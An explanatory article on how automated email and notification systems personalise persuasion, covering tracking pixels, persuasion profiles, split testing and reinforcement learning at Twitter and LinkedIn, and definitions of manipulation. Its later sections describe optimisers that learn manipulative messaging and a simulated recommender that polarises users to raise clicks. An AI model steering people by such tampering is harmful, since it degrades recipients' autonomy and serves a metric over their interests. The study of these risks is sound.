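# Automated persuasive email: how software steers recipients and why it is hard to detect

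## How an automated email system works and what counts as manipulation

Automated persuasive email is email that software sends to change what people do, with the software also deciding who gets a message, when it arrives and what it says. Most of it is ordinary marketing. A shop wants a second purchase or an app wants its users back, and neither has the staff to write to a million people individually. A traditional mass mailing has the same purpose, but these systems also measure how each person reacts and use that to choose the next message. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) lists Duolingo, LinkedIn, Netflix, Pinterest and Meta among the companies that have worked on this kind of automated messaging, by email or push notification (an alert that an app puts on a phone's screen). All three authors work for Aampe, which sells such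 a system.

The operator of an automated email system sets a target metric, which is the measured response from recipients that the system has to increase. The metric can be opens, clicks, visits, purchases or a mix of these.

### The messaging loop

Suppose a company sells monthly subscriptions to online exercise classes and wants to win back members who have let theirs lapse. Its software has to choose a member, a time and a text, send the email, find out what the member did, and adjust its next choice.

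A simple trigger can determine who gets an email and when. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, tested such a system on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service, who wore a motion sensor and had to upload its readings to a website. The software emailed anyone who had gone three days without an upload, sent a second email after six, and then stopped until the user uploaded something. Newer systems also learn the timing. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues at Aampe, 2025) describes software that picks from several short menus, such as channel, hour, frequency, tone of voice, greeting and offer, and then sends the closest match among messages marketers have already written. Using separate menus keeps the learning manageable, because five menus of six options make 7,776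 possible combinations but give the software only thirty options to learn about.

The system learns what the member did largely through tracking pixels. A tracking pixel is an image, usually tiny, that is stored on a remote server rather than in the email. To display it, the member's mail program has to request it from an address that is usually specific to her. From that request, the sender learns that she opened the email, when, and from which IP address, according to the *Recommendation on Tracking Pixels in Emails* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL considers that a sender needs the recipient's consent to use openings for tailoring content, frequency or channel. Links can carry the same kind of identifier, so the sender can also tell who clicked, as the email-security survey *SoK* (2018) describes.

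Recorded email opens have become unreliable. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that the Mail app now downloads remote content in the background by default, whether or not the person engages with the email. A server can therefore log an open that never happened. In the 2011 fitness trial, a reminder counted as a success only if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it. Today, those 24 hours could start before the user had seen the reminder.

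Clicks and purchases are more reliable, but it is hard to tell whether an email caused them. A member who renews a week after an email may have been about to come back anyway. Abboud and colleagues first score a member's activity around the time of the message by adding up weighted events, such as opening the app, viewing a page or paying. To get an event's weight, they divide how common it is when the goal (say, a renewal) follows by how common it is when the goal does not follow, then take the logarithm. Events closer in time to the message count for more. They then take the change in her score from before the message to after it, and subtract the change over the same days among similar people who got no message. If her score rises by 8 and theirs rises by 5 because it is January, the message gets credit for 3. This correction is sensible, but the method still credits a page view because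 page views usually go with renewals, even if this particular one does not lead to a renewal.

The last step is to update the software's estimate of how well an appeal works. Kaptein and van Halteren's software kept a separate estimate, for each user and each type of appeal, of the chance that the appeal would succeed. If the starting guess is μ and carries as much weight as M emails, then after n real emails and k successes the estimate becomes (k + Mμ) / (n + M). They started appeals to authority at 52 per cent and gave that guess very little weight, equivalent to about one and a half emails. With those settings, a single ignored email lowers the estimate to 31 per cent, and a single success raises it to 71 per cent.

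Kaptein and van Halteren's software and Aampe's both use Thompson sampling to choose the next message. For each appeal, the software draws a random number from the range of plausible success rates, then sends the appeal with the highest draw. An appeal with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes draws the highest number and gets tried. As evidence accumulates, the software nearly always sends the appeal that works best on that recipient. Kaptein and van Halteren call the stored estimates a persuasion profile.

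Once running, the loop needs little human attention. Jeunen and colleagues followed a delivery app's system for eleven months as it messaged lapsed users from a pool of 8.8 million, and for the last seven months no marketer supplied or refined anything. The system could use email, but the clicks they report came from push notifications. A holdout group of a tenth of the users kept getting the app's standard messages for comparison. An operator can see which appeals work and on whom, but the loop does not record how an appeal influences the reader.

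### How an email changes what people do

Some emails are only reminders. The standard message in the fitness trial told users that three days had passed since their last upload and asked them to connect the sensor soon, which is enough for someone who meant to do it and forgot. Other emails give new information. If the exercise company has cut its price or added a class at a better hour, an email about the change gives a former member a reason to return that she lacked when she left.

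A third method persuades the reader without requiring her to think through the argument. Dual-process theories in psychology hold that a message can change attitudes by a central route, in which the reader weighs the merits of the argument, or by a peripheral route, in which she responds to cues surrounding the argument using easy but fallible rules of thumb. The best-known list of such cues is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles. People return favours, including favours they never asked for (reciprocity). They value what is rare (scarcity) and defer to legitimate experts and officials (authority). They try to stay consistent with what they have said or done before (commitment), do what others do (consensus), and say yes to people they like (liking). An email can use any of these principles to support the same request. For example, the exercise company can offer a free class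 before asking for the renewal (reciprocity), quote a physiotherapist (authority), or mention how many former members came back this month (consensus).

None of this is automatically improper. Kaptein and van Halteren point out that peripheral cues are often accurate. For example, if a product has nearly sold out, many people have probably bought it, perhaps for good reasons. But a cue is informative only while it depends on the fact it stands for, and a system that inserts cues because they get results removes that dependence. One of the trial's scarcity messages urged users to "make sure you do not miss out" on a service that was in no danger of running out. The theory also deserves some caution, since Kaptein and van Halteren report that researchers have had serious difficulty replicating findings in this area and that a meta-analysis of the effects of argument strength found mixed results.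 The two routes are more useful for labeling kinds of message than for explaining how a particular reader processed one.

An email can also mislead recipients about its sender, by bearing the signature of a coach who does not exist or claiming expertise that nobody involved has. One authority message in the trial read, "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data." That sentence is honest if coaches do recommend it and deceptive if nobody asked one. The upload that follows and the updated estimate look the same in either case.

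Repetition acts alongside all of these, but it doesn't always help the sender. In the fitness trial, reminders succeeded less often the longer people had used the service and the more reminders they had received. Repetition can also make a weak claim seem stronger, as when fearmongers exaggerate a minor danger by mentioning it repeatedly.

### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Writers disagree about what counts as persuasion. Some include threats and force, and others reserve the word for reasoned argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. The paper is about AI-generated text, but its definitions depend on what a text does to its reader, so they apply equally well to an email that a marketer wrote and software selected.

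| Term | Meaning | In an email to a lapsed member |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist | Any attempt to win her back that she could ignore |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | News that the price has dropped by a third, when it has |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making | A message built to make her ashamed of her body |
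| Deception | Manipulation that instils a false belief | A countdown to a deadline that does not exist |
| Nudging | Arranging a choice so that one option becomes likelier, without removing the others | A renewal page with the annual plan already ticked |
| Coercion | Influence by an irresistible incentive, such as a threat | A threat to send debt collectors unless she renews |

Nudges and emotional appeals can be either legitimate or manipulative. Every renewal page needs some layout, and El-Sayed and colleagues count a layout as manipulative when it exploits a bias to hide or distract from the most relevant information. They accept that relevant feelings belong in good deliberation, so an email is not manipulative merely because it moves someone. Many emails combine rational persuasion and manipulation in one paragraph, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to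 sustain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same conversation.

Their distinction between two kinds of harm is more useful for judging a whole system. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, and honest persuasion can cause it too. If a false deadline scares our member into renewing and she then enjoys the classes, she has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. If she renews because of an accurate price and then cannot pay her rent, the only harm is in the outcome. Both cases raise the exercise company's target metric by one renewal.

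El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on circumstances. A prompt to count calories can help one person but endanger another who is already underweight. They rank deception and openly manipulative strategies as the riskiest mechanisms and personalisation as the least risky, because fitting good reasons to a particular person respects her reasoning. That seems right when the reasons are good, but they add that personalisation also makes manipulative techniques more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at anxious people. The messaging loop personalises according to measured responses, regardless of whether the reasons it presents are good.

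### Four features, and the trouble with intent

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation without mentioning the sender's intent. Many older definitions include intent, which makes them hard to apply to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features on which definitions differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but does not offer a single definition.

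A system has an incentive to influence people in a certain way if doing so raises its reward in training. More exactly, a diagram of causes and effects must contain a path from the system's action to its reward that passes through the change in the person. In our example, an email about lost progress might worry a member, and the worry might lead them to renew. A system can have this incentive without acting on it, for example because it lacks the data or has never tried the message that would work.

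Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. They acknowledge that nobody agrees on how to establish this. One proposal they discuss requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The fitness trial's software had other messages to send, observed uploads, and estimated how likely each message was to produce one, so one could say that it intended the upload. But it had no representation of the user's reasoning, so it is hard to see how it could have intended to bypass that reasoning. Another proposal asks whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A Thompson sampler passes that test because it drops an appeal that stops working, yet few people would say that a table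 of success rates intends to manipulate anyone. Large language models pose a different difficulty, because whatever model of the world they have is implicit and hard to inspect.

Dropping intent from the definition of manipulation altogether also has a drawback. A system that tries different messages will sometimes send a manipulative one by chance, and under a definition without intent, that one message counts the same as a consistent pattern of manipulation.

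Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. They leave open whether she must be unaware of the aim of the influence or only of its method. When an exercise company emails a member, for example, she knows the company wants her money, but she probably does not know that software picked a sentence in the email because she responded to a similar one in May.

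Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires knowing what would have happened without the action, since people also change on their own. A holdout group can provide part of the answer, but only for average behaviour. It cannot settle whether members who renewed are better off for having done so, which is a question of values as much as measurement.

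### Who, if anyone, chose it

Which of these features are present depends on where the manipulation starts. In the clearest case, the people who run the system intend to manipulate recipients and use the software as a tool. The exercise company, for example, writes a false deadline into its emails and uses the software to find the members who fall for it.

In another case, the operator wants something legitimate, such as renewals from people who would enjoy the classes, but the system ends up using manipulative means to get it. Abboud and colleagues argue that their design keeps businesses in control because people write and maintain the components. This does prevent the software from inventing a lie, but the software can still learn that one slightly shaming line works very well on a few thousand members and send it to them every week. The marketer who approved the line never saw who would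 get it or how often.

In the remaining case, the system pursues a result nobody chose. For example, the company might reward its software for each lapsed member who comes back. Discounts bring people back, so the software sends discounts, and members gradually learn to cancel and wait for the next one. Reactivations rise, so the software is rewarded even though customers now leave more often, which the company never wanted. Both this kind of drift and the use of means the operator would not have picked are unintended steering.

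Deliberate manipulation is the easiest of these to audit for someone with access to the company's files, because somebody decided on it and may have left a brief, an instruction or an invented deadline in the template. When a legitimate goal has led to manipulative means, or the software is optimizing for a result that nobody chose, there is no such decision to find. Every text in the library may pass review, so an auditor would have to track who received which messages over months and compare what those people did with what they would have done otherwise. Carroll and colleagues rate live systems as highly difficult to study in almost every relevant respect, including access, scale, duration and the choice of baseline. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies that tailor messages this finely may generate too many versions to monitor, or even to recover later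 if someone asks to see them.

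## Split tests, persuasion profiles and learned timing, to 2022

Before software kept a record of what works on each recipient, operators used split tests to find one email that worked on most of them. In a split test, the operator draws a random sample from the mailing list, divides it at random into groups, sends each group a different version and compares the responses. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in everything except the version they get, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the emails. The operator then sends the best version to everyone outside the sample.

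### Fundraising emails in the 2012 Obama campaign

Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign ran split tests on an unusual scale, and its staff later explained their method to marketers. Sutton (2013), in *Email Testing*, describes how the email director, Toby Fallsgraff, and his 20 writers worked. For each national fundraising email, the team picked four to six drafts and wrote three subject lines for each, which made 12 to 18 combinations. It adapted the drafts to four kinds of recipient: people who had already given in that election, those among them who had saved their payment details, people who had given in 2008 but not since, and people who had never given. The team sent the drafts to a random group from each segment, tested the winning draft's three subject lines, and sent the draft with the best subject line to the rest of the segment. It did this almost daily for months. On 17 October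 alone it emailed 166 segments and ran 84 of those mailings as split tests, according to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*.

The most successful subject line, "I will be outspent", beat 17 alternatives and raised more than $2.6 million (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2012). Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* describes a subject-line test in which the best line would have raised $2.5 million and the worst less than $500,000. That gap overstates the test's value, because a campaign that didn't test would usually have sent a middling line rather than the worst one. Amelia Showalter, who ran the campaign's digital analytics, thought testing might account for $200 million of the more than $500 million raised online. But in the webinar *Email Optimization* (Burstein and Showalter), she called this "a really rough estimate"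 and said the team had been too busy running tests to keep perfect track of their long-term results.

Showalter's team chose winners by donations, even when it also looked at opens and clicks. It used about a fifth of the list for testing and sometimes had to decide within an hour. Because of that deadline, it eventually stopped testing on people who had never donated, who responded too slowly, and left West Coast recipients out of early-morning tests because they were asleep. The winning email was therefore the one that got money soonest from previous donors, and people who had never donated received it too.

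Winning emails also lost their effect over time. The warning about being outspent worked for most of the summer of 2012 and then stopped, and a draft very like a recent winner could fail a week or two later. Staff bet on the results, but Showalter admitted that they weren't very good at predicting them. Even when a split test is good evidence of how a subject line performed with one list on one day, it is rather weak evidence of why.

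Random assignment was more informative when the team had a specific doubt. Conversions were about 300 per cent higher with links that let people donate in one click, but only past donors with saved payment details received those links, and they might have given readily anyway. So the team randomly assigned previous donors to receive either one-click or ordinary links. The test showed the same 300 per cent gain, so the links were responsible for it.

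Showalter said the campaign mostly did not match messages to personality or demographics, because the message that won overall tended to win in every demographic group. Commentators had assumed otherwise. The campaign did personalise the amount it asked for, using a formula based on donation history that sorted people into hundreds of groups, and it added lines acknowledging what someone had already done. Showalter also pointed out that everyone on the list was already a supporter, so her finding may not apply to an audience that needs winning over. Recipients had no way to see any of this. For ProPublica's *Reverse Engineering Obama's Message Machine*, 190 people shared their copies of one fundraising appeal, which had at least six versions. ProPublica could not tell whether the campaign was testing the wording or tailoring it to individuals.

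The campaign could test only as many versions as its writers could draft. Persado, a startup, sold software that also wrote the versions. Hackett (2015), in *You can’t say no to Citi’s robo-clickbait*, describes how the company sorted human emotion into 19 categories, such as fear and gratitude, and claimed to have tens of millions of ways to phrase a subject line. The software generated combinations of words, tested some of them and sent the one that drew the best response. Persado said that the bank Citi's open rate rose by 70 per cent and its click-through rate by 114 per cent.

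Those figures come from the vendor, and neither measures sales. Citi, whose investment arm had put money into Persado, confirmed that it used the software but declined to comment further. Hackett gives neither the starting rates nor the method of comparison, and both matter. If two readers in a hundred clicked before, for example, a rise of 114 per cent means that about four did afterwards.

### The persuasion profile

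A split test picks the appeal that works best on average, and the operator then sends it to everyone, including people on whom it works badly. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier research in which appeals to authority increased compliance overall but could reduce it for up to 35 per cent of people. If that is right, sending everyone the winning appeal could put off as many as a third of the list. The persuasion profile was meant to fix this by making separate estimates for each person.

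To build a profile, a system has to recognise the same person each time, make one request in several ways, and measure the response, all of which is easy by email. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes profiles based on questionnaires from profiles based on behaviour. A behavioural profile needs no cooperation from the recipient, who may not know that it exists. It may also serve more than one purpose, because the type of appeal is separate from the thing requested. If a woman uploads her exercise data when coaches recommend it, a system could try expert endorsements to sell her insurance. Kaptein and van Halteren expected designers to use this kind of personalisation across many applications.

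The updating formula, (k + Mμ) / (n + M), is a weighted average. The appeal's success rate with the person (k successes in n emails) gets a weight of n, and the starting guess, μ, gets a weight of M. The formula includes the guess because a few emails are poor evidence. Suppose an appeal works 70 per cent of the time on people in general but has worked only 30 per cent of the time on one person. Some of that shortfall is probably bad luck, so the best estimate for her lies between the two figures and moves towards her own rate as she receives more emails.

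Kaptein and van Halteren did not choose M directly. They chose how uncertain the starting guess should be, expressed as a variance, and M followed from the equation

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (M + 1).

For authority, the designers set μ at 0.52 and the variance at 0.1, which gives M = (0.52 × 0.48 / 0.1) − 1, or about 1.5. If a user opens two authority emails and uploads nothing after either, her estimate becomes (0 + 1.5 × 0.52) / (2 + 1.5), or about 0.22. If a third authority email succeeds, the estimate rises to about 0.40. Had the designers given their initial guess the weight of 50 emails, the two failures would have lowered it only from 0.52 to 0.50. A low M lets the software adapt to a person after a few emails, but it can also misjudge her on so little evidence.

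The random draw in Thompson sampling limits the damage from such misjudgements. After those two failures, authority has the lowest estimate of the four options in the trial, since consensus started at 0.50, scarcity at 0.47 and the plain reminder at 0.39. If the software always sent the option with the highest estimate, a user who happened to be travelling when both authority emails arrived might never get another, but with random draws she still could. The draws for one email might be 0.35 for authority, 0.81 for consensus, 0.12 for scarcity and 0.44 for the plain reminder, so she would get consensus. For a later email, authority might draw 0.60, the highest of the four, and be sent again.

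The formula treats each person's chance of responding to an appeal as fixed, a weakness that the draw does not correct. In the fitness trial, reminders lost their effect as they accumulated. When every email is becoming less effective, the software lowers its estimates for whichever appeals it happens to be sending.

### What the fitness trial found

Kaptein and van Halteren tested their system on people who joined the fitness service between January and May 2011, and followed them until July. They wrote two short paragraphs for each of three principles (scarcity, authority and consensus) and added one at a time to the standard reminder. Before the trial, 80 people rated how motivating each message was on a seven-point scale. The plain reminder averaged 3.46. The authority messages scored highest, with an average of 4.21, just above the middle of the scale.

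The software then randomly assigned each new user to one of four groups. The table's last column shows how much the odds of success fall over ten further reminders, with time in the trial held constant. These figures are calculated from the coefficients in Kaptein and van Halteren's statistical model.

| Group | What its members received | Reminders that succeeded | Users who dropped out | Fall in odds over ten more reminders |
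|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The plain reminder every time | 28.5% | 25.1% | 42% |
| Best pretested | An authority message every time | 24.2% | 26.0% | 45% |
| Random | Any of the four types, by chance | 25.6% | 20.8% | 32% |
| Adaptive | The type chosen by the persuasion profile | 26.3% | 18.9% | 14% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate. The gap between 28.5 and 26.3 per cent is small enough to be chance, but it shows no sign that persuasion profiles helped. Neither the type of appeal nor the user's group made a significant difference to success overall.

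Kaptein and van Halteren base their claim on the last column. A profile cannot help with someone's first reminder, because the software has no data on her yet, so they looked for a benefit that grew with the number of emails. Success declined more slowly in the adaptive group than in the control group (p = .017) or the best-pretested group (p = .006). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, so chance alone would rarely produce differences like these. Their model also fit the data better when it allowed each appeal to work differently on different people (p = .006), which supports the idea behind the profile.

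The most important comparison is with the random group, because its members got the same variety of messages without any learning. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = .13). Perhaps people just tire more slowly of varied reminders, in which case the operator could get much of the benefit by shuffling the messages, without profiling anyone. Kaptein and van Halteren acknowledge that they cannot claim with certainty that their method beat random choice, and they suggest that a longer trial might settle it.

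The model also assumes that all four groups started from the same success rate. That is reasonable for the adaptive and random groups, whose first messages were chosen in nearly the same way. It is less reasonable for the other two, because one got only plain messages from the start and the other got only authority messages.

The dropout figures look more impressive and matter more to a business, but they are no more reliable. The trial counted as a dropout any user who uploaded nothing in its last 30 days. The differences between the four groups were not significant overall (p = .15), and the random group again came close to the adaptive one. The analysis also covered only users who had received at least three reminders, which affects the dropout figures in particular. The software stopped after two unanswered reminders, so the results leave out anyone who lapsed once and never came back,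 and those are the people a better email would most need to reach.

*Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) compared adaptive and non-adaptive persuasion systems in online retail and reported higher revenue from the adaptive one. *Evaluation of computer-tailored motivational messaging in a health promotion context* (D'hondt, 2019) was a randomised trial that examined lasting effects in a health programme. Adapting the messages improved people's attitudes towards the attempts to persuade them but did not necessarily change their behaviour in the longer term.

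D'hondt criticises earlier research for judging persuasion by the immediate reaction. The fitness trial's profiles, for example, were based only on uploads made within 24 hours of opening an email. A person can respond to every reminder and be no fitter by the end of the year. Persuasion profiles rest on a plausible idea about individual differences, but the evidence to 2022 that they change lasting behaviour is thin.

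### Deciding whether to send at all

Operators must also decide when to send email and how often. The Obama campaign gained little from testing the hour of sending. Even emailing people at the time of day when they had previously donated did not increase donations. Frequency mattered far more. In what the team called the More Email Experiment, a selected group received extra emails over a longer period. They gave more money, and although more of them unsubscribed, the losses were manageable. The campaign then sent more email to everyone, which Showalter thought had brought in $20 million to $30 million.

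She said unsubscribes were a lesser concern because the campaign would be over after the election. Most operators have no such end date. A shop that annoys a customer into unsubscribing loses whatever that customer might have bought in later years, and a test that measures only this week's sales will miss the loss. From about 2018, engineers at social networks worked on this problem for push notifications, and by 2022 both Twitter and LinkedIn had tried reinforcement learning on it. The results below are all from notifications, but they bear on email because the decision has the same structure. An earlier framework for limiting message volume was designed for email before engineers extended it to notifications.

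As O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?*, their account of Twitter's software, a system that counts only the immediate response will always send even a dull notification, because there is some chance that the user will open it and an unsent one can't be opened. The harm comes later, when she starts to ignore notifications or switches them off. Operators usually limit sending with rules of thumb. Twitter had a daily limit for each type of user, and it sent a notification only if the predicted chance of an open exceeded a threshold. Engineers had to find the thresholds by running split tests, and repeat them whenever the rest of the system changed.

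Reinforcement learning treats the messages to one person as a single sequence of decisions. At each decision, the software uses a description of her situation, called the state, to choose an action, which here means sending or waiting. It then receives a reward, such as 1 if she opens the notification and 0 if she doesn't. The software aims to maximise the total reward up to some horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less, and the choice of γ has large effects. If the software decides every four hours and γ is 0.9, a visit one week away counts for about 1 per cent of a visit now. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 66 per cent.

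The state in Twitter's version contained only the type of user and her streak, meaning how many notifications in a row she had just opened or ignored. O'Brien and colleagues calculated each user's usual open rate from the first half of her history, then used the second half to see how far the rate rose or fell after streaks of different lengths. Users were more likely than usual to open the next notification after opening several in a row, and less likely after ignoring several.

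From this the software could put a value on waiting. Let p be the chance that a user opens the notification on offer. Let V₊ be the discounted number of later opens to expect if she opens it, V₋ the number if she ignores it, and V₀ the number if the software sends nothing and leaves her streak as it is. Sending is worth p(1 + V₊) + (1 − p)V₋, and waiting is worth V₀. Sending is therefore better when

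p > (V₀ − V₋) / (1 + V₊ − V₋).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software predicts 5.2 later opens after an open, 4.9 after an ignored notification and 5.0 after sending nothing. The threshold is then 0.1 / 1.3, so it should send only if the chance of an open is above about 8 per cent. If the software ignores later opens, all three values are zero, so the threshold is zero and it goes back to sending everything.

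The calculation assumes that streaks cause the change in behaviour, but someone who reads notifications only at weekends will have streaks of ignoring and opening them that no notification caused. The data could not show how much of the pattern was causal, because Twitter's earlier rules had left no random variation in who got what. O'Brien and colleagues therefore introduced a number, κ, for the share they believed to be causal. If people on a certain streak open 40 per cent less than usual and κ is 0.2, the software treats a drop of 8 per cent as caused by the streak. They then tried several values of κ on real users.

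The test lasted 33 days. The table compares some of the policies with Twitter's existing rules. The figures for total opens are calculated from the changes in sending and open rate, and O'Brien and colleagues report the other figures.

| Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | Total opens | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
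| Learned, κ = 0.2, limit raised by two | −5.8% | +8.0% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.5% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6, limit raised by one | −12.7% | +14.7% | +0.2% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues prefer the learned policy with κ at 0.2, which sent fewer notifications than the existing rules and still brought slightly more people to Twitter each day. Sending everything brought in even more people, and more opens, throughout the 33 days, so an operator who looked only at daily users over that period would have chosen it. The case against sending everything depends on later harm, which the test did not detect. No policy significantly changed the number of people who kept notifications switched on, though O'Brien and colleagues explain that such changes are rare and hard to measure.

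An email version would have the further problem that records of email opens are unreliable, so the operator would have to build streaks from clicks, which are scarcer.

### Which message brought the visit?

An open can be traced to a particular message, but operators often care more about visits, and a visit may come days after a notification, after several notifications, or for unrelated reasons. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem at LinkedIn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, using notifications that could wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Each user had a queue of these notifications, and every few hours the software decided whether to send the one at the top.

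LinkedIn's previous system estimated the effect of each notification separately. It predicted the chance that a user would visit with the notification and without it, then divided the difference by the chance without it. A notification that raised the chance from 10 to 12 per cent scored 0.2, while one that raised it from 50 to 52 per cent scored only 0.04, because that user was already likely to visit. The system sent a notification if its score passed a threshold, which had to be set by trial and error, usually over one to three weeks. But the effect of a notification depends on what came before it, and two sent an hour apart may have less effect than two sent three days apart.

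Yuan and colleagues' replacement counts any visit before the next decision as a reward, instead of trying to credit visits to individual notifications. The state includes when the user last visited, how many notifications she has had recently and how many unseen ones the app's icon shows. For each state, the software learns a score for sending and a score for waiting. Each score is the number of visits expected before the next decision, plus γ times the score of the best choice at that point. A visit she would have made anyway raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

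This requires data on what happens when the software sends and when it waits in similar situations. To get the random variation that Twitter lacked, LinkedIn replaced some of the old system's decisions with random ones for a small percentage of users for a week. It then trained the new software on the stored records, because letting the software experiment freely on users would have exposed them to its early mistakes.

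Learning from old records is unreliable, though. In a simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 versions with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that had generated the data. They estimated each version's performance statistically to choose which to try on real users. In a one-week split test, the chosen version increased visits by 0.30 per cent while sending 3.49 per cent fewer notifications, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37 per cent less often. LinkedIn then adopted it fully. Yuan and colleagues caution that they trained and tested it within one-week periods, so the effect over a year is unknown.

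*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a second LinkedIn system, which combined several aims in one reward. The reward was a weighted sum of visits and clicks, minus a penalty for every notification sent. People at the company set the weights, and in doing so decide how much interruption a visit is worth. When Prabhakar and colleagues increased the weight on visits in an offline evaluation, the software learned to send more notifications.

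The live test by Prabhakar and colleagues also shows how such a system can go wrong. Software that learns from records can overrate actions that rarely appear in them, because there is little data to correct a guess that is too high. With an ordinary learning method, the system sent 7.72 per cent more notifications than the previous one, and weekly users fell by 0.69 per cent. Prabhakar and colleagues then used a method that lowers the estimated value of actions poorly covered by the data. Notifications fell by 1.73 per cent, visits rose by 0.24 per cent, and the company extended that version to all users.

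These systems can be right on average over millions of decisions, but nobody can say whether a particular message affected the person who received it. Prabhakar and colleagues note that people often visit when the software has sent nothing and stay away when it has sent something, so a single visit is very noisy evidence of a notification's effect. When they trained the software on predicted visits instead of recorded ones, visits rose by a further 0.35 per cent.

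Software that counts later rewards can also gain by making a user more responsive to future messages. The Twitter policy assigns value to an opened notification partly because it makes the user more likely to open the next one. In this test, raising responsiveness mostly meant holding back weak notifications. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an open does not guarantee that the user got any value from it. A series of opens prompted by alarming or misleading notifications would earn the same reward as one prompted by useful notifications.

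## The argument that an optimiser will change people to meet its target, 2019 to 2023

Twitter's notification software got better results when users became more responsive, and a mailing system could similarly get better results if its recipients came to want different things. Between 2019 and 2023, a small group of AI researchers worked out when software would learn to change people in this way without anyone telling it to. They mostly had recommender systems in mind, which pick the articles, posts or videos a person sees, and they tested their ideas on simulated users. None of them tested email, but the argument applies to any system that sends the same people a series of messages and counts their responses.

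Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). How people respond to an email depends on their interests, beliefs and moods as well as on the email itself, and emails can change all three. The argument is that an operator who rewards a system for responses to a whole series of emails therefore also rewards it for changing recipients in ways that make them respond more later. The operator only wanted clicks, but the metric counts a click from someone the system has changed the same as any other.

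### One alarming email

Suppose an operator emails 10,000 people and its target is clicks. Of these, 1,000 are interested in the subject and click 20 per cent of the time, while the other 9,000 click 2 per cent of the time. An ordinary email therefore gets 200 + 180 = 380 clicks. Better writing raises that to 400 on every send.

The software could instead start with an alarming email. This gets only 300 clicks, because it puts many readers off, but it makes 900 of the uninterested people interested. From then on, 1,900 people click at 20 per cent and 8,100 at 2 per cent, so an ordinary email gets 380 + 162 = 542 clicks. Over one send, better writing gets more clicks, 400 to 300. Starting with the alarming email gets more over two sends, 842 to 800, and over ten, 5,178 to 4,000. If later clicks are discounted over an endless series of sends, starting with the alarming email is still the better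 policy whenever the discount factor is above about 0.41, so even software that halved the value of clicks with each send would choose it.

The alarm can still overtake better writing if it changes the interests of fewer than a tenth of uninterested readers, as is likely with a single email. If it wins over only 200 people, later sends get 416 clicks each, and the alarm needs eight sends to overtake better writing. If it wins over 100, later sends get 398 each and it never catches up. Carroll and colleagues accept in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them. But an influence that is small rather than negligible only delays the gain, and a weekly newsletter reaches its eighth send in under two months, though the new interest has to last that long.

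### Would software find the strategy?

Software may not discover a strategy even if it would work, so Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning system would find one. Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles in turn, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other kinds. Research on social media suggests that seeing a lot of the opposing side's content can make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this effect into the simulation, so a left-wing user who was shown right-wing articles became more likely to click on left-wing ones.

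They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series trying out centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly sent right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. By then the users had become more left-wing, and it sent them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategies on users whose profiles were not in its training data. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly got what they already liked.

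Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Under their definition, a system exploits user tampering when its choices differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on what users want. The definition doesn't require the software to represent anyone's opinions, and this recommender stored only how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked on.

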